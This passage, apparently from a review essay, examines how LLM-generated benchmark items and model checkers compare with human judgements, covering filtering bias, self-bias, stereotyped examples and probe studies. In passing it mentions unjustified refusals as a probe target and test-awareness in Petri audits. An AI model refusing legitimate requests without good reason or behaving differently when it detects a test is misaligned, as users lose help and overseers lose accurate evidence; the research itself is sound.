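Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna checked every pair. In one version, they chose the better sentence, as the people had. In another, they rated each sentence on its own from 1 to 5, and a pair was flagged if the intended sentence didn't get the higher rating. To compare the models with people, Tang and Qu shuffled the human judges 1,000 times. Each time, the first one, three or five judges acted as checkers, and the remaining judges' votes were the standard for both these checkers and the models.

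| Checker | English: agrees with majority | English: unsupported pairs found | French: agrees with majority | French: unsupported pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 86.2% | 50% |
| Three people | 91.9% | 46% | 91.3% | 50% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 92.9% | 49% |
| One model, forced choice | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% | 90.3–91.4% | 38–46% |
| One model, ratings | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% | 73.5–79.0% | 68–75% |

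On the English pairs, each of the three models making a forced choice agreed with the majority more often than a panel of five people did. But each model found at most a fifth of the unsupported pairs, while a single person found nearly half. Letting the models vote didn't help, as the vote found 11% of the unsupported pairs.

### Why a checker can agree so often and find so little

A checker can agree with the majority on most pairs and still miss most of the unsupported ones, because so few pairs are unsupported. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs are unsupported. A person who flags 25 of them, but also flags 95 of the 950 good pairs, agrees with the majority on 88% of all pairs. A model that flags only 5 of them and 10 good pairs agrees on 94.5%. A program that always picks the intended sentence, and so flags nothing, would agree on 95%.

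The model scores higher than the person because it makes fewer random slips on good pairs, which are 95% of the test. But it is much worse at telling good pairs from bad ones. Youden's J, from the previous section, is 0.40 for the person and 0.09 for the model. The model's value is low enough to make the corrections described in that section very unstable.

Adding human judges didn't increase the share of unsupported pairs they found, probably because speakers were almost evenly divided on many of those pairs. The chance that a person notices a plainly wrong label should therefore be higher than the 47% figure. Adding judges did increase the share of objections that were justified, which on the English pairs rose from 16% for one person to 32% for five.

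When asked for ratings, the models found more unsupported pairs, but they also flagged between 5% and 23% of the pairs that at least three quarters of people supported, depending on the model and the language. Tang and Qu later showed the models the intended label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it. On the English pairs, this found 28–40% of the unsupported ones, with more false alarms than forced choice.

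To compare checkers on both kinds of error, they used F1, a score that is high only if a checker finds most unsupported pairs and is usually right when it flags one. By this measure, the best model checkers did a little better than one person and worse than three. On the English pairs, the best model scored 0.254, compared with 0.239 for one person and 0.331 for three. On the French pairs, the best model result was 0.366, from a vote of three models, compared with 0.304 for one person and 0.409 for three.

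This comparison is less certain than it looks. Tang and Qu set a rule in advance that the best model must score clearly below three people on the English pairs. It scored 0.077 lower, but with only 19 unsupported pairs, the 95% interval ran from 0.304 lower to 0.150 higher. Under their rules, this was a "weak pass".

They had also decided to leave a dataset out of this verdict if its human judgements were too unreliable, meaning that the correlation between support in the two halves of the judges was below 0.5. It was 0.54 in English and 0.45 in French, so they left out the French pairs.

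A correlation this low means chance partly determines which pairs are unsupported. If 60% of all speakers would choose the intended sentence, a panel of 12 would still leave the pair unsupported about one time in three. This noise makes every checker look worse at finding unsupported pairs, but it can't easily explain why models found so many fewer than people did on the English pairs, since both were judged against the same votes.

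### Flagged pairs are harder for the models under test

If a model checker made only random mistakes, researchers could compensate by generating more pairs. The larger worry is that the checker and the models under test rate the same sentences as bad. Deleting whatever the checker flags would then remove the pairs those models get wrong.

To test this, Tang and Qu ran ten open models on both sets. A model got a pair right if it gave the intended sentence a higher probability than the other. They used Gemini's ratings, which had the highest F1 on the English pairs, as the main filter. They then looked only at pairs that most people supported, and compared those Gemini had flagged with those it had accepted.

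The ten models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the flagged pairs (interval 15.8 to 22.1), and every model did worse on them. The same was true for each of the other six checkers (the remaining model and prompt combinations, and the vote), with gaps of 18 to 32 points. The main gap was still 16.4 points when the comparison included only pairs that at least 75% of people supported, so it wasn't mainly due to pairs that barely had a majority.

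One might suspect that Gemini favours models from its own developer. But of the ten models under test only Gemma comes from Google, and its gap of 18.3 points was slightly smaller than the average. Choosing a checker from a different company is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. (The next section discusses the separate advantage that a model can have on a test it wrote itself.)

Two French pairs illustrate the pattern. In one, 92% of the judges preferred a sentence with "copinages" (here, plugs for friends' work) to the same sentence with the English word "plugs". Six of the seven checkers flagged the pair, and only two of the ten models under test preferred the intended sentence. In the other, 92% of the judges preferred "matériaux" to "médiums" as a word for oil paint and watercolour. All seven checkers flagged this pair, and again only two models preferred the intended sentence.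 Deleting these pairs would hide a real difference between the models and the speakers.

Removing every pair that Gemini flagged raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs left them unchanged. Some of that increase is legitimate, because the flagged pairs include unsupported ones, where models lose points for disagreeing with a doubtful label. In French, Gemini flagged 85 unsupported pairs and 341 supported ones. Removing them all would raise the share of supported pairs from 93.4% to 97.9%, but it would also discard the hardest supported pairs, which make up more than a fifth of the total supported.

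Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 87.9% on the full French set. Its score rose to 91.0% when the researchers removed only the pairs that people didn't support, and to 94.4% when they removed the pairs that Gemini flagged. On average, the ten models scored 3.4 points higher with Gemini's filter than with the human one.

Rankings barely changed with any filter the researchers used, with at most 2 of the 45 possible pairs of models switching places. Using a model as the filter would therefore do little harm if the goal is only to choose between models, but it could badly mislead someone who wants to know whether models have mastered a phenomenon. Wrong labels leave the claim that a model does well fairly safe, but a model filter weakens even that claim because it raises scores.

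### How far the result extends

The headline gap comes mostly from Quebec French. Only 23 of the 364 supported pairs that Gemini flagged were English. The English gap was similar, at 15.7 points, but its interval was wide, from 2.7 to 28.9. Filtering the English set with Gemini gave the same average score as filtering it with people, because Gemini flagged only 31 English pairs.

Any checker's objections, human or not, may also pick out hard pairs. Tang and Qu tested this after seeing their main results. Supported pairs that a single person objected to were 13.7 points harder for the models under test, and those that a majority of three people objected to were 21.7 points harder. All seven model checkers picked out harder pairs than one person did. Gemini's ratings showed no larger gap than the three-person majority. Only the forced-choice checks showed a larger one, by 6 to 10 points, and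 for one of them the difference could have been chance.

So part of the effect is that people and models both have trouble with difficult sentences. But a majority of three people flagged 5.9% of the supported pairs, while Gemini's ratings flagged 19.4%. Even with a similar gap, deleting three times as many hard pairs makes a test considerably easier.

Tang and Qu repeated the analysis on 756 Dutch pairs from BLiMP-NL as a stronger check, fixing the prompts, the main filter and the criteria before running any model. Supported pairs that Gemini flagged were again harder, by 13.4 points (interval 5.4 to 21.1), and removing flagged pairs raised scores by 1.6 points more than removing pairs at random. The comparison with people was weaker this time. All seven model checkers picked out harder pairs than one person did, but the difference was clear for only one model, and human and model filtering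 gave almost identical average scores. The Dutch speakers had rated single sentences rather than choosing between two, so support doesn't mean quite the same thing here as in the other sets.

All the models tested were fairly small, with at most 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Larger models would probably make fewer mistakes on these pairs, which could shrink the gap, but they might also share more of the checkers' preferences, which could widen it.

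The study also does not establish why the gap exists. Tang and Qu suggest that the checking models and the models under test learn from similar text, and so assign low probability to the same sentences. Rare words may be part of the reason. Either explanation would probably also apply to generated items, but none of the three sets was written by a language model, and BLiMP's pairs came from templates.

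### Rating a whole benchmark

Besides choosing a sentence, a model can rate an item more broadly. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026), models judged tests for customer service chatbots. Each item describes a customer's request and how the chatbot should respond under a company's policy. The models rated from 1 to 10 how well the expected response fitted the request and the policy, and listed the policy rules that the request would break.

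As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 items in the same way, and the team compared these judgments with those of three models. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.67 on Kendall's tau-b, which measures how often two sets of ratings put items in the same order. Ignoring ties, 0.32 means that the model and the researcher ordered 66% of all pairs of items the same way, and 0.67 means 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models agreed with the researcher most when counting broken rules, where the lowest correlation was 0.55. With only one human judge, we can't tell whether a second person would have agreed with the first any more than the models did.

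Koren and colleagues also damaged some tests on purpose by swapping the expected responses between items. The ratings fell steadily as the share of swapped items grew. This shows that a model can detect obvious faults, but a response to the wrong request is much easier to spot than a subtle mistake by a generator.

In Koren and colleagues' results, a test written by people was rated about as low as tests written by two small Llama models. They attribute this partly to the style of the human-written test, whose expected responses usually give only the outcome, such as whether to approve a cancellation. The rating instructions penalise missing steps even when the outcome is right, so a low rating can reflect brevity rather than error. This makes it risky to compare such ratings across benchmarks.

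The written explanations were more useful than the numbers. In one item, the expected response was for the chatbot to offer travel insurance to someone who had already booked. The model's explanation was that the policy allows insurance only at the time of booking, which a person can confirm in a minute by reading the policy.

### Choosing items for people to examine

Models are therefore best used to choose which items people check first. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them. On the French set, the judges would have read 426 pairs instead of 1,693. With three judges at 15 cents each, the rate Kaushik and colleagues paid for a check, that would cost about $190 instead of $760. The judges would see 85 of the 112 unsupported pairs, and could keep the 341 good pairs that Gemini flagged.

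For this purpose, asking a model for ratings is better than asking it for a forced choice. A false alarm takes only a little of the judges' time, but an unsupported pair that the model accepts may never reach a person. Each of the three models found fewer than half of the unsupported French pairs with forced choice and at least two thirds with ratings.

People also need to read a random sample of the pairs that the model accepted. On the English set, Gemini's ratings missed 11 of the 19 unsupported pairs, which only human judgements revealed. Suppose researchers working on the French set also check 200 of the 1,267 accepted pairs and find 4 unsupported ones. At that rate of 2%, about 25 of all the accepted pairs would be unsupported. Adding the 85 from the flagged group gives about 110, or 6.5% of the whole set, close to the true figure of 6.6%. The extra sample would cost $90. It would also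 let the researchers estimate the share of unsupported pairs that the model found, here 85 of about 110, which is a far better measure of a checker than how often it agrees with people.

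## Do generated items test the phenomenon or the generator's idea of it?

All the checks so far start from items a generator has written, so they cannot detect what it leaves out. Let P be all the sentences that express uncertainty, in the proportions in which people use them, and let G be the sentences a generator produces when researchers ask for uncertain ones. A validation rate estimates how much of G belongs to P, but not how much of P the generator covers. In search engine evaluation, these quantities are called precision and recall, and a test can have perfect precision with very low recall.

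Suppose every uncertain sentence in the door test contains "may", "might" or another modal verb, and judges accept every label. By Kärkkäinen's count, modal verbs make up 17.8% of the uncertainty markers in native English conversation. A model that gets 99% of the sentences with modal verbs right, but 60% of the others, will score 99% on this test and about 67% on one with the same proportion of modal verbs as conversation. The accuracy bounds that follow from a validation rate apply only to the kinds of item the test contains, so they don't cover the second test.

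Generated items can test the generator's idea of a property rather than the property itself in four ways. The generator can misunderstand the property, write only textbook examples, write in a style that models recognise, or supply labels that repeat its mistakes.

### Misunderstood concepts

A language model can define a concept correctly and still misapply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, the models still failed in 40% of their attempts to write an example under given constraints, and in 40% of their attempts to edit a text so that it became, or stopped being, an example. A generator makes the same kind of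 edit when it writes the second sentence of a minimal pair.

Asking a generator to define "uncertain" before it writes a test is a weak check. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that definitions are better evidence of understanding in people, because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a good exam question will reveal the mistake. A model's misunderstandings may not follow such a pattern, so a person who reads twenty good sentences from a generator can't safely conclude that it has grasped the property.

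The same study measured whether models accept their own examples. The researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. The score is the share of contradictions, doubled so that 0 means none and 1 means as many as guessing would produce. Nine models averaged 0.22, or contradictions in about 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored worst, at 0.64, or about one case in three. The best scores were 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1, which both reason at length before answering. Current generators of that type probably contradict themselves less often than the average suggests.

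*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes a harder version of this test. In one prompt, it asks models for a clear but non-textbook example of a concept, then tests whether models recognise the result as valid. This version is more relevant to test writing, since a model that knows only the textbook cases could pass the easier one.

Researchers can cheaply run a similar check on their own items by asking the generator, in a fresh query, which label each sentence should have. If the new label contradicts the original, the item is wrong or ambiguous, or the generator's second answer is wrong. Agreement shows much less, because a generator that labels every "should" as an obligation will mislabel "The door should be locked by now" both times.

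Human judges who name the property without seeing the label would probably catch that sentence. But the same misunderstanding also keeps valid sentences out of the test. If the generator treats "should" as never expressing a guess, it won't produce "They should be home by now" as an example of uncertainty, and judges will never see it. A misunderstanding therefore lowers the validation rate when it produces wrong items, but not when it leaves valid ones out.

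### Textbook examples

A generator that applies a concept perfectly may still write only the most typical examples of it. How much such a test misses depends on how varied the property is. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured this for the data used to train *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Checkervarty trained them to recognise whether a conversation is high-stakes, whether the assistant's reply could injure someone, and whether the reply does what the user asked.

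Four language models wrote the training conversations. In one version, their prompt contained only a definition of the property and one contrastive example, which is roughly how a researcher might request test sentences. Checkervarty scored the probes by the chance that they rank a random positive conversation above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the property was following instructions, probes trained on 590 of these conversations averaged 0.71 across six test sets. Probes of the same design reached 0.98 when trained on the same kinds of conversation as the test sets. The probes could therefore learn the property, but the generated conversations didn't contain enough of what they needed to learn it.

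Each of the six test sets contains a different way of failing to follow an instruction, such as refusing without good reason, contradicting a document the user supplied, or embellishing a text. A definition and one example were apparently not enough to get the generators to cover all of these.

High-stakes conversations were much more alike. When Checkervarty had the generators write each kind of conversation separately, a probe trained on one high-stakes kind scored 0.98 on the others, compared with 0.80 for following instructions. If training a probe to spot unjustified refusals doesn't fully teach it to spot embellishments, a good test score on refusals is probably weak evidence about embellishments too. The same experiment could help researchers decide how many kinds of item a test needs, using only the generated items.

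However, generated items may make the kinds look more alike than they are. On samples that Checkervarty drew from the same sources as the test sets, the two figures fell to 0.87 and 0.59. For following instructions, there were fewer of these samples than generated ones, which may explain part of the drop. But for high-stakes conversations there were more, so sample size probably doesn't explain the drop there. Perhaps a generator's refusals and embellishments resemble each other in ways that real ones don't.

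A narrow test can fail to reveal a real weakness. Van Elburg and colleagues compared GPT-4o's questions with human-written ones by measuring how well systems ranked the passages they retrieved. On GPT-4o's questions, every system did well on this measure, even one that could retrieve only a single passage, because the top passage was often enough to answer the question. On most of the human-written sets, the single-passage system was clearly worse. The systems' standings on this measure were nearly unrelated between the two kinds of question, with an average correlation of 0.08. GPT-4-Turbo's reading tests, described earlier, may have been easier for a similar reason.

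A 2024 audit, *Improving Model Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, compared human-written and model-written questions in a dataset from 2022. Models responded very differently to the two sources, even within one category. The questions' embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning, also formed clearly separate clusters. Someone testing a category with questions from only one source could therefore have reached a conclusion that the other source didn't support.

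The audit found faults in both the human-written and the generated questions, including hints in the answer options, missing questions or options, and invented content. Some questions drew the same response from every model, so they couldn't distinguish one model from another. We therefore can't assume the human-written questions were right. The gap between the two sources shows that they don't measure the same thing, but it can't show which is closer to the intended property.

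The auditors also proposed a new way to generate questions, which largely removed these problems. They measured success partly by a quality grade from a language model. Such a grade can reveal a missing answer option, but it is a poor test of whether the examples are too typical, because the grader may be biased toward the same kind of examples as the generator.

### Recognisable style

Even when the items are varied and correct, their wording can favour some models over others. A model has *self-bias* if it does better on a test that it wrote or graded than it otherwise would. *Silencer* (2025) divides this advantage into three parts. A model may find its own style easier to understand, choose topics that suit it, and repeat its own labelling mistakes when it takes the test.

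To separate the effect of topic from those of style and labels, the study defines a version of the test in which people paraphrase the model's questions and supply the answers. Any advantage the model still has must come from the choice of questions. Topic, style and labels all contributed to self-bias in tests of mathematical reasoning and language understanding, and wrong labels contributed the most.

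*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) separates the advantage a model gets by writing a test from the one it gets by grading it. Its main task is translation, where a model can both write the source texts and grade the translations. The two advantages compounded, and each model ranked itself first, contrary to its peers' consensus. This happened even though a translation test has no answer key that the model could have got wrong.

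The study suggests the cause may be the generator's limited skill in some languages. When a model writes in a language with little training data, its texts tend to be repetitive and to break down in characteristic ways, and it handles those flaws better than its competitors do. More varied source texts reduced self-bias, though not equally for every model. An English test about doors should therefore show less self-bias than a test in a language the generator writes badly. The study also found that a leading model can reliably test open models if they are much weaker.

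Another model could paraphrase the items to hide the generator's writing patterns, but *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* warns that this may introduce the paraphraser's own. Human paraphrases would avoid that but cost nearly as much as having people write the items.

Questions alone can change how models rank. When van Elburg and colleagues ranked five language models, the disagreement described earlier also appeared on measures that ignored the reference answers, so errors in GPT-4o's answers can't fully explain it. The style of GPT-4o's questions may have contributed, but the experiment couldn't separate style from difficulty.

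Style can also reveal to a model that it is being tested, which matters when researchers want to know how it behaves in ordinary use. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* compares ways of imitating real users' messages. Base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, produced messages that were hard to tell from real ones. Asking a chat model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write such messages worked much less well. But these tools did little to improve the realism of tests run by Petri, an automated system that examines models' behaviour. One realistic message may not help much if the rest of the situation still looks staged.

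### Labels that repeat the generator's mistakes

Wrong labels are especially harmful when the model that supplied them also takes the test. Suppose model A writes 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, and its own answers become the labels. It answers 940 correctly and always gives the same answer when asked again. Model B also answers 940 correctly, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's. The two models are equally good, yet A gets a perfect score:

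| How researchers treat A's labels | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Use all 1,000 as they are | 100% | 89% |
| Drop the 60 items with wrong labels | 100% | 94% |
| Correct the 60 wrong labels | 94% | 94% |

Dropping the bad items doesn't remove A's advantage, because those are exactly the questions that A gets wrong. The remaining test has a validation rate of 100% but is still unfair to B. Correcting the labels solves the problem, as long as the questions have a right answer. Researchers who want to test the generator should therefore correct mislabelled items wherever they can.

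Real models don't always repeat their answers, which would reduce A's advantage. They also tend to share mistakes, and a mistake that B shares with A would raise B's score. A third model with different mistakes would then be at a disadvantage against both.

Researchers can avoid much of this by fixing the label before the generator writes anything. Bommarito (2026) did this in *SHELF* for a test of library cataloguing. In the newer part of the collection, language models wrote each document to fit a specified subject, genre, audience and other features. Four models then tried to identify the subjects of documents from the whole collection, which 25 models had written. They had no consistent advantage on documents from their own model family, where their accuracy ranged from 5.3 percentage points lower to 2.7 points higher than on the rest.

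This fits the finding in *Silencer* that labels matter more than style, since the subjects did not come from a model's answers to questions. But the comparison is only descriptive, and the documents from different families may have differed in difficulty. A fixed label also doesn't guarantee a correct item, because a generator that misinterprets "should" can produce the wrong sentence for a label that someone else chose. If the same model is then tested on that sentence, it will probably misinterpret it in the same way.

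### Probes and features tested on generated text

Researchers who study the internals of language models also use generated text, because they need many examples that differ in a known way. To test whether a model represents certainty, for example, they might train a probe to distinguish its internal activity on "The door is locked" from its activity on "The door may be locked". If all the uncertain sentences contain "may", a successful probe could be detecting only that word.

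Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes to recognise whether a chatbot would need outside information to fulfil a request, whether it would need to do calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, as booking a flight does. GPT-5-mini wrote 720 of the 920 requests in the main test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the labels and quality. The other 200 came from existing benchmarks, with some additions by GPT-4.1-mini. Choo and colleagues describe their reviews as automated quality checks, and their study involved no human participants, so the labels have no human validation rate.

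They did, however, run a useful check on surface cues. Probes in four models got all three labels right for 92.5–94.8% of requests. Classifiers that had access only to the text of the request did so for 83–86%, and one of these just counted words and pairs of words. Most of the probes' success was therefore possible without looking inside a language model.

This is partly because of how the researchers defined the labels. The label for whether a request changes something depends on the request's literal verbs, so "find a hotel" counts as only looking, even if the user intends to book. This rule makes the labels consistent, but also easier to predict from single words.

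For a harder test, GPT-5 wrote requests with misleading cues. One says a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many the report lists. The title suggests the chatbot has to check live stock, but the answer is in the request. On 220 such requests, the text-only classifiers fell to 36–39% and the probes to 58–62%. The probes evidently captured something the text-only classifiers didn't, but they still lost 30 to 34 points. They may have relied partly on the same cues, or the requests may have been harder in other ways.

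Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, had screened these requests by independently predicting their labels and checking for ambiguity. Such a screen may remove the most misleading requests along with the faulty ones. A similar risk appeared in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, where model filters removed pairs that were hard for other models.

Choo and colleagues' main finding is that models represent these requirements internally but can't reliably report them. When asked to classify the requests in words, the four models got all three labels right only 54–69% of the time. But the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models had only the definitions and four examples. A probe with that much training can learn the labellers' habits as well as the property itself. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods had different kinds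 of access to the model. Human labels on a sample would help show how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the labellers' idea of the categories.

Textbook examples are a more obvious problem in *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. These tools split a model's internal activity into thousands of features, in the hope that each will correspond to something a person can name. GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects, and the benchmark measures how differently the features respond to the two stories in a pair. Gulko and colleagues describe a manual review of the subjects but not of the stories.

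Following the prompt, the model wrote about each subject in its "high, extreme form" and then about its exact opposite. For "computer", one story is about a machine that maps the weather and cracks codes without failing, and the other is about a useless device that can't add two numbers. The stories contrast, but they also differ in tone, and few people write about computers in either way. Part of the score comes from the single feature that differs most between the stories. A feature that responds to triumph or gloom could therefore earn a high score even if it has little to do with computers.

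Gulko and colleagues found that their scores ranked pairs of autoencoders in the same order as an existing benchmark 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had adjusted the scoring formula to maximise this agreement, and the simplest formula gave 70.1%. The existing benchmark also relies on language models, so agreement with it doesn't show whether the stories are typical of real text. Gulko and colleagues warn that their stories may favour models that capture the style of GPT-4, and recommend reporting other measures as well.

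### Baselines that see only surface cues

Researchers use a surface-cue baseline, a deliberately limited classifier, to find out how well a system can score on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. The cleanest version withholds information essential to the task. In the natural language inference case described earlier, the classifier saw only the second sentence of each pair.

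*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes some habits that leave such clues in human-written items. When crowd workers had to write a sentence that might or might not be true, they often added a purpose. Given a description of a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was selling them to help provide for her family. Their contradictions often contained "not".

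Generated items can contain the same clues in a stronger form. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained two classifiers on the second sentences of human-written items. The classifiers were 64% and 72% accurate on other human-written items, and 82% and 88% accurate on items written by GPT-4, although neither had trained on GPT-4's text. GPT-4 may have picked up the crowd workers' habits and applied them more regularly than the workers did. This is a direct example of a test that contains its generator's stereotype of the task.

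For the door test, researchers can't hide the essential part so easily, because the wording itself expresses the uncertainty. A classifier that learns that "may" signals doubt has learned something true. Bommarito makes the same point about library subjects, noting that a document about birds ought to contain the word "birds", so the useful comparison is with natural text. In their first 200 words, 19.1% of the generated documents contained the exact name of their subject category, compared with 6.1% of passages from Project Gutenberg, a collection of human-written books.

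Bommarito tested how much these words mattered by deleting terms connected with each document's labels and running 21 models again. As a control, he deleted the same number of random words from the same documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell from 0.798 to 0.764 without the label terms but was 0.797 after the random deletions. On the Gutenberg passages, removing label terms lowered the score only about a third as much. The extra clues therefore inflated the scores, but the models' ranking hardly changed in either case.

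Keeping prompt words out of generated documents can make the documents cover fewer of their assigned topics. When Bommarito told one generator not to use the topic words as labels, leakage of those words fell from 82.2% to 4.4%. But in a blind check of documents from two generators, the share of assigned topics covered also fell, by 11.7 points (interval 3.4 to 19.5), and he kept the original prompt.

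A good baseline for the door test would be a simple classifier trained on pairs with "may" and "might", then tested on pairs with "should", "I think" and "will be locked by now". If the classifier does nearly as well on the new pairs, it is probably using something other than the uncertainty marker, such as length. Sentences in which the usual cue suggests the wrong answer, like "The door may look locked, but it isn't", would more directly test the model being evaluated.

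### A human-written or natural comparison set

A surface-cue baseline can show that a test is too easy, but not that it lacks whole kinds of sentence. To find those gaps, researchers need sentences the generator didn't write. They could take 200 sentences from recorded conversations, have several people judge how certain each speaker sounds, and run the same models on them. Even with so few sentences, a score of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 85%, narrow enough to reveal a large gap from a score of 98% on the generated test.

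The two scores may differ for several reasons, which researchers can partly separate by sorting the sentences by type of marker. Suppose a generated test has 900 pairs with modal verbs, of which a model gets 99% right, and 100 pairs with other markers, of which it gets 89% right. Its total score is 98%. If the test had the same mix of markers as conversation, where 17.8% are modal verbs, the score would be about 91%. The difference in mix therefore explains about 7 of the 18 points between the generated and natural sets. The other 11 or so must come from differences within each type, such as harder sentences or doubtful labels, or from chance.

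Bommarito compared the cataloguing documents with two natural collections, the Gutenberg passages and library catalogue records. The same simple classifier, trained and tested within each collection, scored 0.88 on the generated documents, 0.51 on the Gutenberg passages and 0.56 on the catalogue records, so the generated test was much easier. But the ranking of 24 models on the subject test with generated documents correlated fairly well with their ranking on each natural collection. The correlation was 0.87 for Gutenberg (interval 0.61 to 0.98) and 0.77 for the catalogue (0.43 to 0.96), though both intervals were wide.

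Bommarito concludes that the generated test is useful for comparing models but can't predict how accurate they would be on a library's records. That seems right for subjects, but the natural collections had no suitable labels for genre and audience, so nobody knows whether those rankings carry over. No person labelled any of the generated documents either, so it's impossible to say how many of the models' errors a cataloguer would consider errors.

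Human-written text also varies too much to serve as a single standard. The classifier trained on Gutenberg passages scored only 0.21 on the catalogue records, while one trained on the generated documents scored 0.41. A comparison set is most informative when it resembles the language the researchers want to draw conclusions about, such as conversation for a test of how well models understand speakers.

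The generated and natural sets should also have the same categories. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025), probes that identified a text's genre from a model's internal activity scored 0.98 out of 1 on generated text and at most 0.71 on natural text. The natural dataset had more genres to choose from, which would lower the score even if its texts were just as typical of their genres. The natural genres also overlapped much more, so stereotyped generated text may explain part of the gap. A fairer comparison would have run the probes only on the genres that both sets share.

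### Several generators

If several models write the items, no single model's style or mistakes dominate the test, but the test still favors the models that contributed over those that didn't. In the example with models A and B, suppose that each labels half of the questions. Both then score about 94%, which correctly reflects that they are equally accurate. A third model, C, that is just as accurate but makes different mistakes will score only 89%, because it labeled none of the questions.

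One solution is to score each model only on items that other models wrote and labelled. All three would then score 89%. This requires the sets to be about equally difficult, and giving every generator the same specifications can help. Bommarito did this with 15 models for one part of the cataloguing test. They wrote 18,345 documents, and no model wrote more than 9.24% of them. In the full collection, a single model wrote 47.7% of the documents, so the number of generators alone can overstate the variety.

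Using several generators is less likely to solve the problem of textbook examples, because models can share stereotypes. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, classifiers trained on the second sentences from one language model did much better on items from other language models than on human-written ones. In Checkervarty's experiments, the choice among four generators explained essentially none of the variation in the level that probes would eventually reach. The kinds of conversation the probe had to recognise mattered more.

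For the door test, asking four models for "an uncertain sentence" may therefore produce four sets of sentences full of "may". Researchers would probably get a broader test from one generator if they used a record of real speech to list the ways people express uncertainty, then requested each one separately.
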